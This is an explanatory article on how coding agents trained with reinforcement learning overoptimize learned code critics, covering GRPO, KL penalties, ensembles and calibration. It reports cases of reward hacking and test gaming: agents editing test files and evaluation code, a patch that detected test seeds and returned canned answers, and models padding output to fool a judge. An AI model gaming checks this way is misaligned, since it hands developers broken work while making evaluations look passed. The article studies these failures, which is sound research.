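# Overoptimization of learned code critics used as reinforcement learning rewards

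## How a learned critic becomes the reward for a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a software repository over many steps. Developers often train these agents with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, the training system scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most systems compute the score by running tests on the finished code, but some use a learned critic, a second model that estimates whether the code is correct without running tests. A critic can score code that has no usable tests, but it is sometimes wrong, and training rewards code that the critic wrongly scores highly as much as code that deserves a high score. Overoptimization occurs when this goes on too long and the critic's scores keep rising while the code stops improving or gets worse.

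The usual task is to resolve an issue, such as a bug report, in an existing project. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines a task by a repository, a starting commit, a problem statement and a set of unit tests that a correct fix must pass. At each step the agent writes its reasoning, takes an action and receives the output. It finally submits a patch, which is the set of code changes it has made. The full record of reasoning, actions, outputs and patch is called the trajectory, and one sampled attempt is also called a rollout. The test-based reward is 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise. Some of the required tests reproduce the bug and must go from failing to passing; the rest check that the patch has broken nothing else. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used throughout this literature, has 500 human-checked tasks of this form. An agent's resolve rate is the share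 of these tasks on which its patch passes all the required tests.

### Why trainers look for a substitute for tests

To run a repository's tests, trainers first have to get the repository to run. They normally do this with Docker, which packages a project with its dependencies in an isolated container. Sun and colleagues note that installation differs from project to project, that many real repositories never build reliably in a container, and that large training runs have to store, distribute and launch great numbers of container images. *DockSmith* (2026) calls building reliable environments a major bottleneck and trains a specialised agent solely for that task. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rewards for programming tasks, classifies issue resolution under "executable, expensive oracle", meaning that a trustworthy check exists but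 each use of it takes a lot of resources.

Test results are not always trustworthy. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, point out that tests taken from real projects are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which the tests for at least 59.4% of the tasks rejected correct solutions. Rajan also measured how often tests let wrong patches through, by having a language model write patches meant to pass the tests of 49 tasks from the same benchmark without solving the issue, then comparing their behaviour with that of the reference fix. With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the patches, the tests for 22.4% of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix; with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure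 was 57.8%. Not every difference is a bug, and on inputs that the issue mentions, the figures drop to 8.2% and 21.8%.

### From a yes-or-no question to a score

The common kind of critic is a language model with a single question to answer. The trainer feeds it the whole trajectory, usually with the patch, and asks, in Shum and colleagues' wording, "did the assistant successfully resolve the user's initial request?" The permitted answers are YES and NO. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the trainer need not settle for the bare answer and can compute

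$$r = \frac{p(\text{YES})}{p(\text{YES}) + p(\text{NO})}$$

Suppose YES has probability 0.72 and NO has 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Then r = 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) gives the same formula in terms of log-probabilities, and Shum and colleagues adopted it. Since the critic produces only one token, scoring even a very long trajectory is quick.

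The critic learns from trajectories with known outcomes, usually determined by tests. For the SWE-Gym critic, researchers collected 1,318 trajectories whose patches had passed and 1,318 whose patches had failed, and fine-tuned a model to output YES for the first set and NO for the second. Shum and colleagues gathered more than 400,000 trajectories and kept about 100,000 usable ones, each labeled using the tests that the fix was supposed to turn from failing to passing. The critic therefore still depends on tests, but they are run earlier, to label a fixed set of training trajectories. Once trained, the critic can score trajectories from any repository.

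Errors in those test runs become errors in the labels. Rajan examined 873 trajectories that another group had used to train an agent. All of them had passed their tests with patches that differed from the reference fix, and a model-based review judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong. A critic trained on such data would learn to answer YES to some broken code. Shum and colleagues acknowledge this noise and dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, since those often have unfair tests or vague descriptions. They expect a large and varied training set to average out much of the remaining noise.

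A critic of this kind has other limits. It replaces only the final test run, so the agent still needs somewhere to execute commands while it works. Sun and colleagues go further and train a second model to predict the output of those commands. They also object that a bare YES or NO gives little insight into the reasons for a score, and that long, messy trajectories can mislead the critic. For issue resolution, Masud and colleagues recommend keeping tests as the main reward wherever they exist and using learned scores as auxiliaries.

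### Group-relative training

A score does nothing until a training algorithm acts on it. *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, and agent trainers now use it and its variants widely. It works like this:

1. Take one task and sample a group of G attempts from the current policy. The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over trajectories. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question; Shum and colleagues sampled 16 trajectories for each issue.
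2. Score every attempt, which gives the rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Convert each reward into an advantage, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. Change the model's weights so that whatever it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and whatever it wrote in attempts with a negative advantage less so. A clipping rule limits the size of each change.
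5. Sample new attempts from the updated policy and start again.

Many versions also penalise KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy's distribution has moved from its starting point.

Advantages depend only on how attempts within a group compare. If a critic rates every attempt at a task 0.2 too high, the group's mean also rises by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same. A critic does harm when it rates one sort of attempt too high relative to the others.

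Under this formula, pass/fail rewards teach the model nothing when every attempt in a group fails, because every reward and the mean are 0, and so is every advantage. The same is true when every attempt passes, since each reward equals the mean. *RLVP* (2026) gives the example of four rollouts of one bug-fixing task that all fail a hidden test, so the computation used to produce them is wasted. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) treats the all-fail group as the central problem in training agents on hard tasks. Part of the problem may lie in the tasks themselves. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, found that the tasks the team's model never solved included a much larger share of defective ones, with unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions.

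A critic can still provide a training signal when every attempt fails, because its scores almost never tie. Suppose four failed attempts score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.31, which all mean "probably wrong". The advantage is each score's distance from the group mean divided by the standard deviation, which is only about 0.09 here. The last attempt therefore gets an advantage of about +1.3, as large as a clear success might earn. If that attempt is closer to a real fix than the others, the agent learns something it could not have learned from tests. If it only looks closer, the agent learns to produce more convincing failures, on a task where a test-based reward would not have changed its behavior.

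### A crash on an empty list

In a hypothetical example of this arithmetic, a project has a function `average_latency(samples)` that returns `sum(samples) / len(samples)`. A user reports that it crashes with a division by zero when the list is empty and asks that it return 0.0 instead. The agent makes three attempts.

The first patch correctly returns 0.0 before the division if the list is empty. The second wraps the division in a `try` block and suppresses any exception. This prevents the crash, but the function now returns `None` where its callers expect a number, and it hides every other error as well. The third adds a docstring, a comment about "graceful handling of empty input", and the line `if samples is None: return 0.0`. An empty list is not `None`, so the function still divides by zero. The tests check for 0.0, so only the first patch passes, but the critic gives the third its highest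 score because of the documentation.

| Patch | Test-based reward | Advantage from tests | Critic's score | Advantage from critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct length check | 1 | +1.41 | 0.70 | +0.22 |
| Swallowed exception | 0 | −0.71 | 0.35 | −1.32 |
| Well-commented wrong check | 0 | −0.71 | 0.90 | +1.10 |

With tests as the reward, the update reinforces the correct patch and discourages the other two. With the critic as the reward, it mainly reinforces the well-commented wrong check, whose advantage is five times that of the correct patch. The correct patch's advantage is only slightly positive. If it had scored 0.60, it would have fallen below the group's mean of about 0.62, and the update would have made the correct fix less likely.

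The critic correctly rates the swallowed exception as bad and scores the correct fix well above it. One wrong score does little damage, but if the critic also overrates confident comments on thousands of other tasks, group after group pushes the policy in the same direction. Using the critic only to choose among the three finished patches would select a broken one but leave the agent unchanged, whereas training on the critic's scores changes what the agent writes next.

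### What counts as overoptimization

During training, the proxy score is the critic's score, which training raises, and true success is whether the patch does what the user asked. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use "overoptimization" to mean optimizing against a learned model so much that it hinders the true objective. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it strictly, as a regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. For coding agents, it is more useful to define it somewhat more widely, as the proxy score continuing to rise while true success stalls or falls.

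While the proxy score climbs, true success may rise with it, level off, or decline. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, calls the second outcome a plateau and the third divergence. Both are overoptimization, and a single run can go through all three outcomes in turn. A levelling-off in true success proves little by itself, since any agent eventually reaches the limit of its ability. It indicates overoptimization only if the critic's score keeps rising.

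Random noise in the reward is a different and milder problem. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to true quality X plus independent noise Z, both with bell-shaped (normal) distributions. For each extra point of proxy score, expected true quality then rises by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points. If noise and quality vary equally, that is half a point. The proxy exaggerates the gains, but the fraction is always positive, so a higher score still means better work on average. Noise of this sort cannot by itself make quality fall. Experiments mostly bear out its mildness: Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which a Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark although the rewards for 40% of the questions had been flipped, against 75.9% with clean rewards. There are exceptions, and a Llama model broke down when only 30% were flipped.

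Errors that follow a pattern do more harm because the agent can learn the pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic errors can slow training, stall it or make it collapse, depending on their type. In Gupta and Joshi's arithmetic experiments, a model trained with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, against 85.6% with a sound checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The well-commented wrong check is dangerous because the agent can add comments to any code, just as the model could add "python" to any answer.

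Training collapse is a breakdown of the run itself. An unstable update might leave the agent repeating one command or writing tool calls that cannot be parsed, and the critic's score then drops along with the resolve rate. This is not overoptimization, because training has failed to raise even the proxy. The literature uses "collapse" loosely and often applies it to the "python" result too, although in that case the model was rewarded for exactly what it had learned to do. Telling the two failures apart requires plotting both the critic's score and the resolve rate.

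Tampering with tests is a different problem, because the agent interferes with the measurement. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that agents edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4% before the developers added defences. The Qwen Team reviewed one model's trajectories and found that it tampered with the tests in 3.7% of them and with the surrounding evaluation code in 8.3%, though these attempts passed less often than the model's average. Engineers can counter tampering directly by withholding the tests until grading and undoing any edits to test files. Neither measure helps against overoptimization of a critic. The agent in the example edited only the function it was supposed to repair, and the critic has to read that patch to score it.

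### What the user wanted, what the tests check, what the critic predicts

No experiment measures "true success" directly. The written issue may be a poor description of what the user wanted; the Qwen Team found tasks whose instructions referred to private Slack discussions. The tests check some of what the user wanted and occasionally something else, such as a spelling mistake in the expected output. The critic learned from test results, so at best it predicts whether a patch would pass the tests.

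Each layer can fail to match the one beneath it. Suppose the test for `average_latency` checked only that an empty list causes no exception. The patch that swallows the exception would then earn a reward of 1, the same as the correct patch, although callers would still receive `None`. This gap between tests and intent would exist even without a critic. Rajan found real cases among the passing trajectories, including a patch that detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a prepared table. The high score for the well-commented wrong check is a gap between critic and tests, and running the tests exposes it at once.

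Experiments on overoptimization nearly always measure the upper gap, between the critic's score and the test results. They train on the critic's score, still run the tests, and treat the test results as the truth. Gao and colleagues accepted the same limit when they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They could see the proxy diverge from that model's labels, but not whether the labels diverged from what people meant. For code, test results can be wrong in either direction, since a narrow test may reject a correct patch, and a patch like the one that returns `None` may pass the tests without doing what the user wanted. Either error can therefore contribute to a change in the resolve rate.

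## How true quality rises and then falls, and what a KL limit changes

The best-known measurement of overoptimization comes from chat rather than code. In 2022, Gao and colleagues heavily optimized language models to follow written instructions, using learned reward models, and recorded the true score along the way. The true score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. They also fitted simple formulas to these curves. The formulas give the position of the peak and can be used to test whether a limit on KL divergence helps.

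### A large reward model in place of human judges

Plotting such a curve takes far more human judgments than researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the measure of true quality. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 sampled pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. Finally, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter chat model against one proxy at a time and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

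The experiments used two methods to optimize against the proxy. Best-of-n selection samples n answers from a fixed model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning, done here with PPO, a predecessor of GRPO, changes the model itself.

One of their riddles, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how selecting from more samples can affect a single question. With ten samples, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With a hundred samples, it was a muddled description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Results for single questions are erratic (with 30,000 samples, the gold score for this one was back up to 0.55), but averages over many questions give smooth curves.

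### The two laws and the position of the peak

Gao and colleagues wrote their laws in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n selection, the true score relative to the starting policy follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the losses build up. The second law cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the other forms the researchers tried fitted worse. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results at n = 60,000.

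The peak for reinforcement learning lies where the slope of the second law is zero:

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1\right)$$

If α = 1 and β = 0.4, values invented for illustration, true quality peaks at d* = exp(1.5), or about 4.5. The KL divergence there is d*², or about 20 nats.

| KL (nats) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
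| 9 | 3.0 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 49 | 7.0 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

More than half of the total gain arrives within the first nat, and the curve is fairly flat around its peak, so stopping a little early loses little of that gain. By 148 nats the policy is no better than when it started. The position of the peak is also extremely sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from 20 nats to about 106. A trainer who does not know β for a particular critic therefore has very little idea how far it is safe to optimize.

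In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. A larger proxy therefore made the peak later and higher but did not speed up early progress. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed with proxy size. More training data for the proxy also raised the true score and reduced the later losses, though the trend was less regular. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times did not help, but using four times as many different ones did.

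Policy size made less difference than one might expect. A chat model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The comparison covered only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about far larger coding agents.

Gao and colleagues interpret α as partly a measure of independent noise, the milder problem, and attribute β mainly to the policy producing kinds of output that the proxy was not trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to score longer answers higher, even well past the point where extra length is useful.

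The same shape has since appeared with newer models and other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions, with written grading criteria as the reward, improved on a separate gold measure until about step 240, when it reached 31.2%. The gold score then declined while the proxy climbed to 72%. The shape seems to be general, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to operating such systems, warns that the coefficients fitted in 2022 do not transfer directly to code review or other deployed settings.

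### How far best-of-n selection can move

For best-of-n there is no need to estimate the KL divergence from samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With n = 32, this is 3.47 − 0.97, or about 2.5 nats. Each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7 nats, so a thousand samples give about 5.9 and 60,000 give about 10. It grows slowly because picking the best of n attempts cannot make any particular attempt more than n times as likely.

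Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect, and they advise against comparing the two methods on that scale, so these 2.5 nats are not directly comparable to the 20 in the reinforcement learning example. The methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. But best-of-n has a ceiling that reinforcement learning lacks. A critic that chooses among 32 patches can promote only what the agent already writes fairly often. In training, each update starts from the policy the previous one produced, so a habit that was one in a million at the start can become routine.

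### What a KL penalty does

A trainer can try to hold the policy near its starting point by charging for the distance. In its usual form the penalty changes the reward for a trajectory τ to

$$r(\tau) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

where π is the current policy, π₀ the starting policy and λ the penalty's weight. An attempt that has become much more probable than it was at the start loses some of its reward.

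In the earlier `average_latency` example, the critic scored the well-commented wrong check 0.90 and the correct patch 0.70. If λ is 0.05, training favors the wrong check until its odds relative to the correct patch have grown by a factor of exp(0.20/0.05), about 55, at which point the penalty cancels its 0.20 lead. If λ is 0.2, the factor is only 2.7. The wrong check gains in both cases because the penalty slows the shift but doesn't change the critic's ranking. It slows the agent just as much in learning a correct fix that the starting model rarely wrote.

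Gao and colleagues tested KL penalties of several strengths and found that the true score depended only on the policy's KL distance from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a shorter distance, with the same true score as an unpenalized run at that distance, so in effect it stopped training early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and true scores. The researchers add that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

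That caution looks justified. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained chat models with and without a penalty and stopped all the runs early. The penalty still improved results, which suggests it does more than substitute for early stopping. A 3-billion-parameter model won 52.8% of comparisons with reference answers when trained with the penalty and 44.2% without it. For a model half that size, the figures were 27.6% and 21.7%.

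A more basic limit does not depend on training settings. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes a fixed checker that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 50% of responses at first, and 20% of those are wrong, so 40% of all responses are correct. If training raises the acceptance rate to 60%, but 40% of accepted responses are now wrong, the reward rises while correctness falls to 36%.

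Two situations can have identical policies and identical critic verdicts, but with the correct and wrong accepted responses swapped. The trainer records the same data in both. Any rule that uses only this data, such as a KL penalty, therefore makes the same update in both, and if it suppresses wrong responses in one, it suppresses correct ones in the other. Moya and colleagues conclude that no regularization of this kind can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. A guarantee requires outside information about correctness, such as an audit of a sample of accepted responses. A KL penalty may still help when the critic is most accurate near the starting policy, which is often the case.

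### Errors with heavy tails

Even a very tight KL limit can fail if the critic can make enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed errors, meaning roughly that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the critic mistakenly scores one in a billion of the starting policy's outputs above 1,000. A new policy produces such outputs one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves exactly as before. Its average proxy score rises by about 1 or more and its real quality hardly changes, yet its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.013 nats. If the tail continues this way, with one output in 10¹⁸ scoring above a million, then producing those outputs one time in a million yields the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00003 nats. The KL divergence needed for this gain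 approaches zero as the policy moves further into the tail. With an exponentially thin tail, the same gain requires about 1 nat however far out the policy goes.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty lets true quality grow without bound. They examined two open reward models for chat, whose scores looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed. A search for adversarial text found inputs with higher scores, but they were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

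A patch critic that outputs a probability of YES is safe from catastrophic overoptimization because its score cannot exceed 1. Using the log-odds as the reward would remove that protection. Ordinary overoptimization can still occur. Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall, and Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because errors and quality are not independent. In their example, the proxy is right on average at every level of quality and its errors are light-tailed, but only middling outputs have any error. Selecting for very high scores then yields middling outputs whose errors happened to be large and positive.

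Where the proxy's errors lie therefore matters a great deal. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared different patterns of error and found that a proxy that is wrong among its highest-scoring responses can look acceptable at small KL and then collapse as KL grows. A proxy that ranked only the top tenth correctly and misgraded the rest came close to the best achievable result at moderate KL. This suggests that, for a coding agent, a critic's mistakes about polished, plausible patches do much more harm than its mistakes about hopeless ones.

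### Penalizing a different distance

One response is to keep the idea of a limit and change what it measures. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is r under the starting policy. They prove that

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

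Each Δ is the change in a reward since the start, and each σ is that reward's standard deviation under the starting policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence also measures how far the policy has moved, but it is much more sensitive than KL to behavior that used to be very rare. An attempt that has become a thousand times more likely counts as about 7 (log 1,000) in the KL average and about 1,000 in the χ² average.

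If r = 0.8, the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation and χ² is 1, then the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4 and the other values stay the same, the bound drops to −0.25 standard deviations and no longer guarantees any improvement.

As a second change, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the two policies reach each situation (the occupancy measure), whereas the usual penalty compares the actions they would take in each situation. In their simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step left patients far outside the healthy glucose range. The starting policy scored −72.6 in this simulation (in thousands; higher is better), and a policy trained without regularization scored −599. The usual KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no improvement on the starting policy, while a χ² penalty on occupancy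 gave −47.6.

On chat the gain was much smaller. Training with a χ² penalty reached a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 with KL, 16.37 for the starting policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference between the two penalties is within the variation across random seeds. A chat answer is a single action in this framework, so comparing actions is equivalent to comparing situations. A coding agent takes dozens of steps, and each one changes the situation it faces next, which is more like the insulin case. But the method needs an additional network trained to distinguish the two policies' situations, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not test it on software repositories.

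### Avoiding sharp peaks in the critic's score

Ackermann and colleagues replace the distance limit with gradient regularization, which penalizes the size of the policy's gradient, or how steeply the expected reward changes as the weights change. They argue that when a small change to an answer produces a big jump in the critic's score, the jump is probably an error, since true quality rarely changes so abruptly. The penalty steers training away from such jumps. It requires a second gradient calculation at slightly shifted weights, which takes little compute compared with generating the answers.

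Their most relevant test used grade-school mathematics problems with a small language model as judge. The judge could see the true answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. These are the resulting accuracies on the test problems:

| Training | 0.5B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
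| Judge, gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Exact answer check, no regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without regularization, models learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the larger model lost almost all of its mathematical ability. The gradient grew as this began, which could be a warning sign in other runs. Even the best result with the judge was worse than the result with a simple answer check.

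This may not carry over as well to code. The argument assumes that true quality changes gradually between similar outputs, which Ackermann and colleagues concede is debatable for reasoning tasks. In code it is often false. For example, changing `if not samples` to `if samples is None` leaves an empty list unhandled. They also warn that the method may favor a broad region where the critic is consistently wrong. A critic that scores any patch higher for having confident comments would have such a region.

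### Using several critics

Another approach is to train several critics and distrust scores on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with ensembles of five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. The researchers tried the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

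Suppose five critics give the well-commented wrong check 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.45, and give the correct patch scores between 0.66 and 0.75. The wrong check has the higher mean, about 0.78. If the trainer uses the minimum instead, the correct patch gets the higher reward, 0.66 against 0.45, because one critic gave the wrong check a low score.

With best-of-n selection up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final true score by about 30% over single critics, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing disagreement among its critics led to no observed overoptimization in best-of-n selection. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced overoptimization, but removed it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single critic needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered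 the final quality, while the ensembles in these runs kept their gains with the smaller penalty.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used human preference data to compare ensembles of separately pretrained critics with ensembles built from one pretrained model. In best-of-n selection, summaries chosen by the separately pretrained ensemble beat the starting model's in 90% of comparisons, against 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single critic. In reinforcement learning, some overoptimization persisted with every ensemble. The share of assistant answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, and summaries doubled in length. All the critics gave higher scores to lists and longer text, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

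If all five critics in the example give higher scores to code with comments, using their minimum score does not help either. Critics for code seem likely to share such biases, because they tend to learn from similar trajectories with labels from the same tests. Pretraining five separate models large enough to read whole agent trajectories would also be very expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists cheaper designs, including several output heads on one shared model, small add-on modules, and averaging the weights of several critics. These save money by sharing a pretrained model, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that critics with shared pretraining were less diverse than those pretrained separately.

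### From a chat answer to a 50,000-token trajectory

The KL divergence between two policies over a whole trajectory is the sum of the expected divergences at each action, which for a language model means each token. At an average of 0.001 nats per token, a chat answer of 200 tokens has a total divergence of 0.2 nats, and an agent that writes 50,000 tokens reaches 50 nats. On the illustrative curve above, the chat answer would still be near the start and the agent would be well past the peak, although a chart of KL per token would show the same value for both.

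Trajectories about this long are realistic. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a repository agent trained with a context of 131,000 tokens. Part of such a context is file contents and command output, which do not count towards the sum because the agent did not write them. 50,000 tokens is therefore a round figure for what the agent itself writes in a long attempt.

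Multiplying a chat KL limit by the number of tokens does not solve the problem, because the total does not show where the change occurred. Harmless changes in phrasing, spread over the whole trajectory, might add up to 50 nats. But if an agent goes from skipping bug reproduction in 5% of attempts to skipping it in 95%, that single decision adds only about 2.6 nats. Averaged over 50,000 tokens, this is 0.00005 nats per token, which would be invisible on most charts.

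Pinsker's inequality implies that if a policy has moved by a total KL of K nats, its success rate has changed by at most √(K/2). This limit is 10 percentage points at K = 0.02 and reaches 100 points at K = 2, so a budget of 2 nats or more guarantees nothing. A total budget small enough to guarantee anything about a long trajectory would allow almost no learning.

Logged KL values can mislead for the same reason. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning whose accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.333 between steps 15 and 45, while its proxy reward rose and its logged KL increased from 0.0009 to 0.0073. If those KL values covered whole answers, Pinsker's inequality would limit the accuracy difference between the two checkpoints to about 8 percentage points, half the observed drop. The logged values are probably per-token averages, although chance may explain part of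 the drop because the test had only 84 questions.

### Whether code trainers still use a KL term

Developers disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues note that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two open model families, dropped it in 2025 for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Among recipes for repository agents, *SWE-Master* (2026) removes the penalty, while *SWE-MILE* (2026) and *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) keep it with a weight of 0.001. *SWE-growth* (2026) also keeps it, and adds to every update a separate group of attempts that earns no reward and is used only to pull the agent back towards an earlier version.

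A KL weight of 0.001 is too small to protect against a critic's errors. An agent that has moved by 50 nats loses 0.05 in reward, a quarter of the lead that the well-commented wrong check had over the correct patch. If the software averages the penalty over tokens instead of summing it, the penalty is almost zero.

The KL term in these recipes is more likely meant to keep training stable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of annotated training logs, describes a 14-billion-parameter coding agent trained on test results with no KL term. Within about 30 steps its outputs had shrunk to around four tokens, which is training collapse rather than overoptimization. The next run did not collapse. It added both a KL term and Clip-Cov, a rule that limits certain updates to preserve variety in the outputs, so it is unclear which change was responsible. A later run with a KL weight of 0.01 and several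 other changes remained stable to step 146 but learned nothing, which *What Broke & Why* attributes to tasks that were too hard for the model.

There is more reason to limit drift when the reward is learned, but training recipes with learned rewards do not seem to do so. Sun and colleagues describe an objective with clipped updates, advantages relative to the other attempts, and length normalization, and they do not list a KL penalty.

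No published experiment appears to have plotted a patch critic's score and the executed resolve rate against KL during training. The closest are the runs by Shum and colleagues, which used no KL term. Training on their critic alone made faster progress at first but converged to a weaker result. One would expect this from overoptimization, but they did not relate either score to distance from the starting policy. So nobody appears to have estimated α or β for a patch critic, and it is unknown whether a law fitted to short chat answers holds for agents.

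## Two critics that select equally well and train very differently

Researchers usually evaluate a patch critic with best-of-n selection, which requires no training run. They count how often the patch it picks passes the tests. Shum and colleagues tested two critics that performed almost equally well by this measure. Selecting with critic A raised the resolve rate by 4.7 percentage points, and selecting with critic B raised it by 4.5.

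They then used each critic as the reward for reinforcement learning. With A, the agent's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified improved smoothly. With B, training was unstable and eventually collapsed. Shum and colleagues concluded that best-of-n selection doesn't measure enough about a critic, because it depends only on which attempt the critic scores highest, and they proposed two more measurements.

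### AUC and calibration error

AUC is the probability that the critic scores a random correct trajectory τ₊ above a random incorrect one τ₋, with ties counted as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr\bigl(r(\tau_+) > r(\tau_-)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\bigl(r(\tau_+) = r(\tau_-)\bigr)$$

A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. In the `average_latency` example, the correct patch scored 0.70 and the two wrong ones scored 0.35 and 0.90. The critic ranked the correct patch above only one of the two wrong ones, so its AUC on that group is 0.5. Shum and colleagues normally compute AUC over 16,000 trajectories, from 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Critic A reached 0.764 and critic B reached 0.669.

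Expected calibration error, or ECE, checks whether scores match success rates. The researcher sorts n trajectories into M bins by score (here ten), then compares each bin's average score, conf, with the share of its trajectories that succeeded, acc:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a critic gives 60 trajectories a score of 0.90, and 36 of them (60%) succeed. It gives another 40 a score of 0.25, and 10 of them (25%) succeed. The first bin is off by 0.30 and the second is exact. Since the first bin holds 0.6 of the trajectories, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18. Critic A's ECE was 0.077 and critic B's was 0.210, nearly three times as large. B was overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others.

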